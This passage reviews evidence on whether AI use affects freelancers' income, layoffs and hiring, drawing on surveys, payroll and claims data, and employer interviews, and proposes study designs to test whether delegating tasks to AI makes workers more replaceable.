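Freelancers have no salary, so AI can affect their income sooner than it affects employees' pay. There is suggestive evidence that demand on Upwork shifted towards cheaper freelancers in AI-exposed work. For *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, Latif (2026) surveyed 52 online freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. They reported more competition and changes in how they did their tasks. How worried they were about losing work depended partly on whether they had adapted their skills and used AI strategically. The sample was small and the study had no earnings records, so it can't show whether those who adapted kept more clients.

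Evidence on layoffs is limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and colleagues, who studied unemployment insurance claims in California and found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in AI-exposed jobs. In national payroll data, however, separations have not risen. The claims are official records, but they don't show how the laid-off workers had used AI.

Most other evidence comes from what employers say. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, which agrees with the payroll data. However, Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, and successful adopters may have been more willing to talk. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.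 More than 80% said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the previous three years, though on average the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three.

Employers who attribute layoffs to AI may be right, but they may also give that explanation because investors would rather hear about efficiency than falling sales. Other employers may play down AI's role to avoid alarming their staff. Even an accurate announcement would rarely show whether the people dismissed had delegated more to AI than those who stayed.

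### The missing records

To test the claim directly, researchers would need to follow people in the same job at the same employer, some of whom delegate whole tasks to AI while others stay engaged, and collect four kinds of record on each person. Each kind of study so far has only some of these records.

| Evidence | How the person uses AI | Ability before and after, without AI | Actual pay | Whether and how replaced |
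|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data | No, only occupation averages | No | Base pay | Departures, but not the reason |
| Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish data | Whether they use chatbots | No | Yes | No |
| Anthropic's linked survey | Yes | No | Expectations only | Expectations only |
| Experiments on delegation and skill | Yes | Partly | No | No |

No published study appears to combine all four. Researchers using ADP's payroll data can't add information about which firms use AI, because ADP removes the firms' identities. AI companies have their users' conversations but not their salaries, and few employers test what their staff can do without AI.

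To test whether handing whole tasks to AI makes a worker easier to replace, researchers would need records of the worker's conversations with the AI and of what the worker did with the output. They would also need records of whether a similar worker, a cheaper one or the AI took over.

Such a study would also have to be large. Suppose employers replace 2% of engaged workers in a typical year, and delegation raises this to 3%. Researchers would then need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. Even a clear difference could arise because the workers who delegated were less skilled to begin with.

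A large employer could get part of the answer sooner. It could randomly require half its analysts to write their own explanation of the sales figures before seeing the AI's, then test all the analysts without AI after six months and after a year. It could also have a newcomer take over some of each group's reports for a month and measure how much worse the reports became. That would estimate how replaceable the analysts were without anyone losing a job.
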